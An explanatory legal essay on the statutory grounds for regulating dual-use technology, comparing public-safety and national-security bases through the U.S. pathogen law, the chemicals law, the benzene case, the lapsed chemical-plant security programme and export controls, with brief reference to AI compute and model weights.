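# Legal grounds for regulating dual-use technology: public safety, national security, or both

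## What a statutory ground is and why dual-use technology needs one

A regulator may control a technology only for reasons given in a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature. Each of these reasons is a *statutory ground*. For example, a food inspector may close a kitchen because it could make diners ill, but not because the inspector dislikes the menu. For technologies with both civilian and military uses, legislatures have relied mainly on two grounds. The *health-and-safety ground* lets a regulator act because a technology may harm people, property or the environment. The *security ground* lets a regulator act because a technology may strengthen an adversary or weaken national defence. Some statutes rest on one ground, and a few rest on both. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as recorded in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, names both "the common defense and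 security" and the health and safety of the public.

*Dual-use* technology has both civilian and military (or weapons-related) uses. American law defines it in more than one way. For export controls, Title 50 of the U.S. Code counts an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications and also military, terrorism, law-enforcement or mass-destruction ones. For defence purchasing, 10 U.S.C. § 4801 covers products, services and processes that can meet both military and nonmilitary requirements. The first definition serves officials concerned about where an item may end up, while the second serves those who want to buy it. A flask of plague bacteria therefore fits the first definition easily but the second badly, because the military does not seek to buy one.

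Governments now try to control two AI technologies, compute and model weights. *Compute* means the chips, clusters and cloud services that developers use to train and run AI models. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. They are enough to run the model when combined with its code, so anyone who copies them can skip the training. AI is dual-use because both attackers and defenders can use it. General-purpose systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and both criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report. Defenders can use the same systems to find the flaws first.

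Dual-use technology needs a carefully stated ground because of this mixture of users. A government can keep every tank for its own army, but it cannot do the same with anthrax bacteria, which hospitals must identify and vaccine researchers must grow. When Congress legislated on dangerous pathogens in 1996, it declared that they could serve as weapons and that people with legitimate objectives should keep access to them for clinical and research work. Someone then has to decide who gets access, and anyone refused needs a stated reason to argue against.

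### Why an agency must point to a statute

Agencies are the parts of government that carry out laws, such as the health department, the nuclear regulator, and the export office. In the United States, they have no lawmaking power of their own. The Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that "an agency literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it.

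In that case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and radio, wanted state regulators to use its schedules for writing off the cost of equipment when they set prices for calls within a state. The companies on its side argued that slower state schedules would deprive the national network of investment. They may well have been right about the economics, but Congress had denied the FCC jurisdiction over charges and practices for service within a state, and the Court refused to let it take action "which it thinks will best effectuate a federal policy" despite that denial.

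The rule that an agency has only the powers a statute gives it is old. In 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railway regulator, could set freight rates. It returned to its opinion from the previous term, in which it had found no such power in the Interstate Commerce Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* adds that the laws that create agencies also bind the President.

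The legal scholar Adler, in *The Delegation Doctrine*, confines the claim to "the domestic sphere", and the Constitution does give the President some military and diplomatic powers directly. The reach of those powers has long been disputed. They rarely help the government much in controlling private companies, because the Constitution gives most of the powers it wants there (to tax, license or forbid) to Congress.

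### The five working parts of a control

A control is a legal restriction on making, holding, moving or using something. Suppose a legislature passes a Dangerous Pathogens Act that bars laboratories from holding certain microbes without the health department's permission. The Act has five working parts.

1. The *purpose clause* gives the reason for the Act: to protect the public from disease. The ground usually appears here.
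2. The *required finding* is a conclusion of fact or judgement that the department must reach before it may use its power. Here it must conclude, on evidence, that a given microbe could cause serious illness if it escaped.
3. The *legal standard* is the measure for each decision. A laboratory qualifies if there is "reasonable assurance" that it can contain the microbe. Had the legislature written "no risk", no laboratory would ever qualify.
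4. The *power granted* is what the department may actually do. Here it may issue, refuse or withdraw a *licence*, which is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Other statutes grant a power to issue orders, impose reporting duties or ban a thing outright.
5. *Court review* lets a disappointed applicant ask a judge whether the department made the finding, applied the standard and stayed within its power.

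A university applies to hold a new strain of influenza. The Act applies only if the department has already found the strain dangerous. The department then checks the university's air filters, locks and staff training against the standard, and may refuse the application if the filters leak. It cannot refuse because a drug company dislikes the competition, since that has nothing to do with containment, or demand a tenth of the university's research income, since the Act contains no power to tax. The university could challenge either action in court.

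The actual American law on pathogens has the same parts in a less tidy order. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must list each biological agent and toxin found to have "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". In making this finding, the Secretary must consider the effect of exposure, how contagious the agent is, what treatments and vaccines exist, and the needs of children and other vulnerable people. The Secretary must review the list every two years. The standard for laboratory security is that safeguards be "commensurate with the risk". The powers include compulsory registration, inspection and civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for anyone else. The limits include an exemption for diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's specimen, provided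 that they report the agent and then transfer or destroy it as the Secretary's rules direct. Someone whom the Secretary has barred from access can also ask for a review, and the decision on that review is a "final agency action" that the person can challenge in court under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The APA also sets much of the procedure that accompanies these parts. LSU Law Center's *The Delegation Problem*, a teaching text, traces that procedure to a concern that agencies could make binding rules in secret, which Congress addressed in part by requiring them to notify the public.

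The word "finding" can refer to two different things. Congress often opens an act with its own "findings", which are statements of fact that explain why it legislated and work like a purpose clause. The second part requires a finding by the regulator, which must make it again for each new thing it wants to control.

The parts do not substitute for one another. Even a broad purpose clause does not create a power, and the history of the pathogen law shows the gap that can result. In 1996 Congress declared that both the transfer and the possession of dangerous agents should be regulated, but the rules that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then issued applied only to those who sent or received them. At a later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, the subcommittee's chairman, Representative Upton, still complained of inadequate controls on who could possess the agents, for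 what purposes and under what conditions. The anthrax attacks of October 2001 sickened 22 people and killed five of them, according to Greenberger's Senate testimony. In 2002 Congress passed a new act that required standards for possession and use as well as transfer. Ryan (2005), in a law review study of the act, identifies the missing restrictions on possession and a lack of statutory authority to deal with bioterrorism as among the problems it targeted.

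A finding does not create a power either. A recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, once he has declared a national emergency. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs, including a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He had made the required finding, but the tariffs failed on the fourth part, the powers granted. The Act lets the President investigate, block, regulate and prohibit, among other verbs, and six of the nine justices held that none of these included the power to tax imports. The government had conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had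 no other authority to rely on.

### The two grounds and the harm behind each

The simplest way to tell the two grounds apart is to ask what has gone wrong when the control fails.

The health-and-safety ground covers harm to the public, such as illness or the loss of homes, whether it results from an equipment failure like a broken freezer or stuck valve, or from deliberate misuse. It does not require an enemy. The security ground covers technology that strengthens an adversary, even if nobody is hurt for years. For example, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* directs officials to control exports for use in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, acts of terrorism, and military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies, among other purposes. A machine tool that works perfectly and injures no one can still raise a security concern if it is in a factory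 that supports an adversary's military programme.

Terrorism is hard to classify as a matter of either public safety or national security because it injures the public and is also the work of an adversary. Suppose a technician steals a vial of plague bacteria from a laboratory. If he drops it on a train, the result is an outbreak, which is a matter for doctors. If he sells it to a foreign weapons programme, perhaps no one at home falls ill, but a hostile state has gained a weapon. If he sells it to terrorists who release it, both harms occur. Officials cannot know which case they face until somebody finds the vial, and the precautions that would have stopped him (locks, inventories, background checks) are the same in every case.

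Congress has dealt with this by addressing security within the health statute. The pathogen law of 2002 listed only terrorism as an example of the risks to public health and safety that laboratory safeguards must address. In 2022 Congress added release, theft and loss, so the law now lists accidents and crimes alongside attacks. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must write the safeguards together with the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The Attorney General checks the names of laboratory staff against criminal, immigration and national security databases, and the health secretary may keep out anyone whom an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being a foreign agent. If that person sues, the judge may read secret evidence that the person never sees, provided the government makes a sufficient showing.

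All of this sits in the public health title of the code, and the stated aim is still to protect public health and safety. The tools a statute uses therefore don't show which ground it rests on. Conversely, the President imposed the 2025 tariffs under a statute about foreign threats, and one of the two threats he cited was a drug influx that he said had "created a public health crisis".

The choice of statutory ground determines which agency regulates, whom it may regulate, what procedure it must follow, and how closely a court will examine the result.

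### Federal power and state police power

In a federal country, one must also ask whether the national government may act at all. American states have a general power, known as the *police power*, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their people, but the federal government does not. *Bond Defining the Limits of Federal Police Power* (Hall and Greco, 2015) summarises Chief Justice Roberts's account that the police powers in general belong to the states, and that the federal government may exercise only those the Constitution grants it. Congress must therefore rely on a power granted by the Constitution, often its power over commerce between the states. This is one reason the findings at the head of the Atomic Energy Act include a statement that nuclear materials "affect interstate and foreign commerce".

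The case Hall and Greco discuss also began with a theft at work. The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, recounts that Ms Bond took a chemical from her employer, mixed it with another she had bought online, and smeared it on another woman's mailbox. Federal prosecutors charged her under a 1998 statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty against chemical warfare. Read literally, the statute covered her. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction, and the majority objected that the government's reading would create a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime" reaching the simplest of assaults.

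The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) reports that the majority held that Congress had not meant the statute to reach Bond's conduct, and would have had to make such an intention clearer. This description is narrower and safer than Hall and Greco's, which presents the holding as one about the constitutional principles of federalism. Only three justices would have held that the treaty power could not support her punishment, and whether the commerce power might have supported it was not before the Court. So a statute based on national security can cover less conduct than its words suggest, at least where it overlaps with ordinary local crime.

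A state, by contrast, can regulate a laboratory or a chemical plant on health-and-safety grounds without a specific grant of power in the federal Constitution. National defence is not a state responsibility, however, so a state law on a dual-use technology will normally have to rest on safety. Where federal and state rules conflict, the federal rule prevails. But in *Louisiana*, the telephone case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency may displace state law only while acting within the authority Congress delegated to it.

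## How health-and-safety grounds work

A regulator that relies on a health-and-safety ground must show that something can hurt people and that the harm is likely or serious enough to meet its statute's standard. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, sets out in unusual detail what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must do (15 U.S.C. § 2605).

1. *Identify a hazard.* A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a solvent that damages the liver. EPA screens chemicals and gives high priority to any that "may present an unreasonable risk" because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. The screening takes between nine months and a year.
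2. *Estimate the risk.* Risk depends on exposure as well as hazard. The same solvent poses little risk in a sealed pipe and a lot in an unventilated workshop. EPA has to consider how long, how intensely and how often people are likely to meet the chemical. It has three years for this.
3. *Compare the risk with the statutory standard.* EPA decides whether the chemical "presents an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment".
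4. *Set a duty.* If the answer is yes, EPA must impose one or more requirements, which range from warning labels to a cap on production or a ban. They must go far enough that the chemical "no longer presents such risk".
5. *Give notice and take comments.* EPA publishes a proposed rule, lets the public respond, and issues the final rule within two years of publishing its risk evaluation.

The public can also comment earlier, for 90 days on the proposed priority and for at least 30 days on the draft risk evaluation. If EPA takes the full time allowed at each stage, a chemical takes six years to get from first screening to final rule, or a little over eight with all extensions. A faster process applies to an "imminently hazardous" chemical, which the U.S. Code defines as one likely to cause serious or widespread injury before a final rule could protect anyone. EPA must then either make its rule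 effective immediately or go to a federal district court, which can grant temporary or permanent relief.

### Three standards compared

The third step depends on a few words, which differ between statutes. For workplaces, the key phrase is "significant risk", which four justices read into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 in the Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the benzene case.

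| Law | Exact words | What the regulator must conclude | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | "significant risk", read into the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" | Present conditions pose a significant risk to workers' health, and a new rule would reduce it | A limit on a toxic substance must be feasible |
| Industrial chemicals | "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment" | The chemical presents that risk as people make, use or dispose of it | Barred from the finding, considered when EPA chooses a restriction |
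| Dangerous pathogens | "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety" | The microbe or toxin has that potential, given its effects, how it spreads and what treatments exist | Not among the named criteria |

Nuclear law has yet another phrase, "adequate protection", for the minimum safety of a reactor.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", so even a cheap and useful chemical can meet that standard. EPA takes usefulness into account later, when it chooses between, say, a warning label and a ban. It must then consider the effects on the economy, small business and innovation, and whether substitutes exist. Congress rewrote this part of the Act in 2016. The 2010 edition of the U.S. Code required only "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical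 presented or would present an unreasonable risk, and a rule that would "protect adequately" against it. Congress held hearings on further changes early in 2026 but then postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

The pathogen standard sets a higher bar for harm and a lower one for likelihood, because the threat must be "severe" but the microbe needs only the "potential" to pose it. The health secretary considers the organism's effect on people and need not estimate how often it will escape from laboratories, so the list can include a microbe that has never escaped.

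### The benzene case

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of motor fuel, and most of the danger comes from breathing its vapour. At 20,000 parts per million (ppm) in air it can kill within minutes. Persistent exposure above 25 to 40 ppm can damage the blood. From 1971 the federal workplace limit was 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. In February 1978 the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 ppm. It also required employers to monitor the air and provide medical examinations where the level rose above 0.5 ppm.

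OSHA had good evidence that heavy exposure to benzene causes leukaemia, but very little about exposure at 10 ppm or below. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, and those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof, because all three had probably been exposed to other suspected carcinogens elsewhere and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

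OSHA's general policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. OSHA estimated that the benzene rule would require about $266 million in capital spending and up to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and would benefit 35,000 workers. The refineries that produced benzene would spend $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

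The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. No single line of reasoning won five votes, so the leading opinion, by Justice Stevens, is a *plurality* opinion. Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA therefore had the burden of showing that long-term exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk to workers. Stevens also worried that, because employers use thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs over each one for little discernible benefit.

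Justice Stevens gave two examples of how to judge whether a risk is significant. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant". These numbers do not set a legal threshold. Stevens added that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket", and only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that contains the numbers.

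The record included an industry witness's estimate that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk in the petrol example. The estimate is an average, and many of the workers breathed far less than 10 ppm. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and said that, because no level was safe, it had to choose the most protective one. Stevens concluded that OSHA "did not even attempt to carry its burden of proof". He expressed no view on whether the evidence could have supported the rule.

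In 1987 OSHA tried again with more data and set the same limit of 1 ppm (OSHA, *Benzene*, 1987). *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine The Synergist, reports that this rule survived and that OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at that limit. *Standards regulations*, a US health agency's page, gives 5 excess leukaemia deaths per 1,000 over a working lifetime. Both estimates are above Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA did not set a lower limit because it judged that industry could not feasibly meet one.

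The delay between the two rules probably caused deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because estimates of benzene's danger differ across the underlying studies. The calculation also assumes that the 1978 rule would have kept exposures below 1 ppm. Even the low figure is a real objection to the Court's approach, although OSHA could have avoided much of the delay by making the finding in 1978.

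The plurality left open whether OSHA must also show that a rule is worth its cost. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Powell thought costs must bear a reasonable relation to expected benefits. The Supreme Court took up the question a year later and upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, without requiring that comparison. A workplace limit on a toxic substance therefore has to pass two tests, significant risk and feasibility, and the agency need not put a dollar value on the lives it expects to save.

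### Regulating without an accident record

The benzene estimates were possible because factories had exposed workers for decades and researchers had counted the deaths. A regulator of a new technology has no such count. In the benzene case, the government argued that a strict burden of proof would force it to wait for people to die before regulating. Stevens disagreed, because the Act lets OSHA rely on the "best available evidence". He wrote that the agency may use cautious assumptions that risk overprotecting people, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports those assumptions.

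Two later decisions show how much depends on measuring the risk. In 1996 OSHA cut the limit for butadiene, an industrial chemical, from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm, a decision that its *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) bases on both animal and human data. A Justice Department brief on dust in cottonseed oil mills recounts that all the medical experts agreed the dust was more than a nuisance and had biological effects similar to those of textile-mill dust. But nobody had measured the danger, and in 1985 the Secretary of Labor found insufficient evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce.

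A regulator in that position can still collect evidence. Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a limit at, say, 5 ppm and require monitoring and medical tests below it, then tighten the limit if the results showed the limit was too lax. The cottonseed experts recommended medical surveillance for a similar reason.

Before regulating a new technology that has no accident record, an agency needs a plausible account of how it would injure people, some evidence for each step in that account (from laboratory tests, animal studies or a similar technology), and a rough estimate of how likely and how severe the injuries would be. Under a statute like the workplace Act, it is not enough that nobody has proved the technology safe.

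A legislature can move the burden of proof, as Stevens noted Congress had done in some laws on toxic substances. It can also require a decision before a product is in wide use. Under the chemicals law, EPA must review each notice of a new chemical within a set period and determine whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If EPA extends its screening of an existing chemical to get more information and still cannot justify a low priority, it must give the chemical high priority. That leads to a full evaluation, though not yet to a restriction. State legislators writing AI safety laws must also decide who has to prove what.

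### Screening people under a health law

The American controls on dangerous pathogens in 42 U.S.C. 262a, usually called the select agent programme, rest on a health-and-safety ground, but many of the rules are about people and theft. The Department of Health and Human Services lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture keeps a separate list of those that threaten animals and plants, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*. The two departments share responsibility for agents that threaten both.

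Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register and have a lawful purpose. The registration must include, where available, information that helps identify the agent and its source, and the government keeps it in a national database. A laboratory may give access only to people with "a legitimate need". It must send their names to the health secretary and the Attorney General, and resend them at least every five years.

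A laboratory must refuse access to anyone the Attorney General's check places in the legal category of "restricted persons". The health secretary has discretion over whether to allow access for suspected foreign agents and for people whom an agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime or of knowing involvement with a violent organisation. The laboratory must promptly report any theft or loss to the health secretary and the police. Several departments must not release registration records or a site's security measures under the freedom of information law.

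The health secretary can suspend these requirements for up to 30 days, and extend the suspension once for another 30, so that someone can help in a public health emergency. Licensed products such as vaccines are generally exempt. The detailed requirements are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in its final form in April 2005, according to the University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program*.

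The health-and-safety ground limits the programme to listed agents, and the health secretary lists an agent because of what it could do to public health. The controls do not cover a fermenter or centrifuge, even one that could help a foreign weapons programme.

### Chemical plants and deliberate attack

Congress had made no such provision for chemical plants when terrorists attacked the United States in September 2001. EPA did have power to prevent accidental releases, under 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. In 1996 it issued rules that required companies to analyse their hazards and write risk management plans, according to a legal history in Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

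The companies also had to publish those plans. This is a normal safety measure, since neighbours who know what could leak can prepare for it. But the same information could help an attacker choose a target, so in 1999 Congress limited public access to the sections on consequences beyond the plant's fence.

After 2001, EPA considered using its accident power to require security at chemical plants. *Homeland Security*, a March 2003 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no federal law explicitly required these plants to assess their vulnerability to attack or to protect themselves. EPA believed it could interpret the Clean Air Act to require both. There is a sensible argument for that reading, because a ruptured tank releases the same gas whether the cause is an accident or an attack. But the Congressional Research Service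 (2003) noted that existing laws required planning for accidental releases and did not address terrorism, which left EPA's authority unclear.

EPA never tested its interpretation because it expected companies to sue, thought the risk of losing was significant, and concluded that new legislation would work better. In October 2002 the heads of EPA and homeland security had already said that voluntary efforts were not enough. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, required its members to assess their vulnerabilities and improve security, but those members owned or operated only about 7% of the plants covered by the accident rules. In February 2004 GAO found that no federal body checked whether the voluntary assessments were adequate.

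Congress authorised a separate programme in 2006, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The Department of Homeland Security established it in 2007 as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the department chose high-risk sites primarily by the quantity and concentration of the dangerous chemicals they held. This avoided a problem the benzene method would have had, since nobody has a reliable estimate of how often terrorists attack chemical plants. By 2023 about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities were on the high-risk list.

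Each of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering matters such as fences, access control and cyber security. Inspectors from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, were to visit every two years and could order corrections. The sites also had to check staff and unescorted visitors for terrorist ties. Companies cannot see the government's terrorist watchlist, so CISA ran a vetting service for them, which cost about $500,000 a year.

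Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could no longer inspect facilities, order corrections or vet their staff. It had been continuously vetting about 500,000 people.

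It is hard to know how much protection the country lost. Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, estimated that about a third of site visits had revealed security gaps and that vetting had flagged more than 10 people with terrorist ties in all, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. CISA ran the programme and was arguing for its renewal at the time, and the figures do not show how many attacks the programme prevented. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse, although its officials told GAO that the loss of vetting posed significant risks. The companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed, which had borne the burden of the rules, named the same loss as their most significant security challenge.

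Congress had not revived CFATS by September 2026, when GAO described it as discontinued. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* also reports that it "has not come back". CISA still offers voluntary help through ChemLock, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet their staff voluntarily, and seek new authority from Congress if necessary. CISA rejected the recommendation. Its officials said they had no explicit authority to restart the old vetting service, and in May 2026 they were still exploring whether the agency's general duty to support the chemical industry would let them offer another.

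## How national-security grounds work

National-security grounds address risks such as a foreign government using a fermenter, the sealed tank in which a laboratory or factory grows microbes, to grow anthrax for weapons. The American rules on dangerous pathogens do not cover fermenters. The main American statute that regulates civilian goods on national-security grounds is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), at sections 4801 to 4852 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

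### The policy tests in ECRA

ECRA's central power covers "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and an item is any commodity, software or technology, dual-use or not. The U.S. Code's broad definition of dual-use items, which extends even to "law-enforcement-related applications", therefore matters less than it might seem. The real limits on this power are in section 4811, a statement of policy with three main tests.

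The oldest test concerns military potential. Current law lets the government restrict an export that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, if that would harm American national security. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* contains nearly the same words. Neither law puts a number on "significant", so exporters have no benchmark like Justice Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example in the benzene case.

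The *foreign policy* test allows a control where it is necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet a declared international obligation. In October 2020, BIS (2020) began to require licences for exports of water cannon, citing the protection of human rights, which is one of the stated aims. Water cannon have little military value, and the people at risk were protesters in other countries. ECRA can therefore support a control that has little to do with American security in the ordinary sense.

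The *technological leadership* test rests on Congress's statement that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Congress added that this leadership depends on American companies being competitive in world markets, and that officials must apply controls "to avoid negatively affecting such leadership". A company that wants to sell a technology abroad can therefore cite the same test as an official who wants to restrict its export.

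Section 4811 also allows officials to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and only after fully considering the effect on the economy. Congress warned that controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

The last paragraph of ECRA's policy section allows the use of the Act's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, this would bar a rule on water cannon, because such a rule does not serve the objective of making it easier for NATO forces to work together. The sensible reading is that a control must fit the policy as a whole. A court may never settle the point, since Congress exempted ECRA decisions from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

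### One fermenter, from order to penalty

Suppose a company in Ohio gets an order for a 100-litre fermenter from a vaccine maker abroad. The company first checks the *Commerce Control List*, where BIS describes controlled items by their technical features and gives each a classification number and one or more reasons for control. A large, well-sealed fermenter is on the list because it can grow weapons agents as well as vaccines. An ordinary item not on the list can usually be exported without a licence, though it remains subject to the EAR.

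Whether the company needs a licence then depends on the reason for control and the destination. The same tank may go to a close partner without a licence but need one for another country. The rules are stricter for a country that the Secretary of State has found to have repeatedly supported terrorism. The U.S. Code requires a licence for any item that could significantly add to that country's military potential or its ability to support terrorists. The Secretaries of State and Commerce must notify committees of Congress at least 30 days before BIS issues one.

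The company must then check who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the tank. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and other bodies, and a sale to one of them may need a licence even if the same sale to a neighbouring company would not. BIS can change the reach of this list without going to Congress. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended that rule, which is due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extends the suspension.

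To list an entity, officials need reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from several departments can add an entity by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Officials must make their finding about a particular foreign organisation, but do not have to find that an item is dangerous in itself.

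If the company needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which considers more than the buyer. Several agencies help decide, and the U.S. Code requires BIS to give its reasons for a refusal. Congress has expressed the view, without setting a deadline, that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days. BIS may not charge a fee. An applicant who wants to export know-how instead of hardware must also describe the technology in a letter, so that BIS technical staff can judge the effect on security and foreign policy.

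Officials must also refuse a licence if the export would significantly harm the American "defense industrial base", meaning the companies and workers that supply the military. For example, they must refuse a sale that would reduce American production of an item developed through research funded by the Defense Department, even if the foreign buyer is harmless.

No such weighing of interests applies to weapons of mass destruction. An American who wants to help with a missile or a biological weapon needs a licence even if every item involved is otherwise uncontrolled, and the Secretary of Commerce must refuse it if the help would make a "material contribution".

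Suppose the Ohio company ships the tank without the licence it needs. Under the U.S. Code, BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, after offering a hearing. The $300,000 figure generally rises with inflation each year, according to the University of Rochester. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting. Other businesses are then forbidden to take part in the violator's transactions in controlled goods, which could hurt a manufacturer more than the fine.

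The value-based fine can be large. BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, $252 million, the statutory maximum, for unlicensed shipments worth about $126 million. The company also agreed to audits of its compliance programme.

### Technology too new for the list

The control list works for technologies that officials already understand. Congress addressed newer ones in section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Under this section, the President must run a regular interagency process to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that certain existing control lists do not cover.

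The officials draw on public and classified information, on government reviews of foreign investment, and on an advisory committee that looks five to ten years ahead. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must include public notice and comment, which BIS can skip for most other export rules.

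BIS must then set appropriate controls on each technology it identifies, and must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. It does not have to require a licence for some ordinary business, such as selling a finished product that a company already sells generally, or working on an industry standard. The State Department must also ask the relevant international export control groups to adopt the control. If a group has not done so after three years, American officials may decide whether security concerns justify keeping the control unilaterally.

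Cooperation matters because a control by one country may only move the sale to another. The statute requires officials to consider "the effectiveness of export controls", so they can identify a technology as essential and still find little point in a strict control. In *AI Export Controls*, a law review note, Cremean (2025) writes that the United States was slow to adopt list-based controls on AI after flagging it as a high-risk emerging technology. Congress had given agencies the authority to control AI software, but she argues that they held back because many controls would not have worked.

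### Foreign-made goods and foreign nationals at home

ECRA applies to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but its definitions do not specify how far that jurisdiction extends. BIS has filled much of the gap with its *foreign direct product rule*. Under *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made and located abroad can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain technology or software that the rule specifies. It can also be subject to the EAR if it comes from a factory that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, or that has a major component which is.

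If a factory in a third country makes fermenters from American drawings, American law applies to them even if they have never been in the United States, provided the drawings are among the specified technology and the sale meets the rule's other conditions. The seller must then work out separately whether the sale needs a licence. BIS moved its versions of the rule into the part of the EAR on scope to make this distinction clearer (Federal Register, 2022).

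BIS has used the rule for narrower targets over time. In August 2020 it expanded a version aimed at certain companies on the Entity List, and in December 2024 it created versions for equipment used to make advanced chips. Congress wrote its own version for Iran in 2024, which lasts seven years and exempts ordinary food and medicine. To make the rule work abroad, BIS relies on foreign manufacturers' need for American tools, software and parts, which they risk losing if they ignore the rule.

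The law on *deemed exports* covers transfers that never cross a border. Under ECRA, an export includes the release of technology or source code to a "foreign person in the United States". If the Ohio company shows controlled design drawings to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, so the company needs a licence if sending the drawings there would need one. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, an oral briefing or a factory tour can also count as a release.

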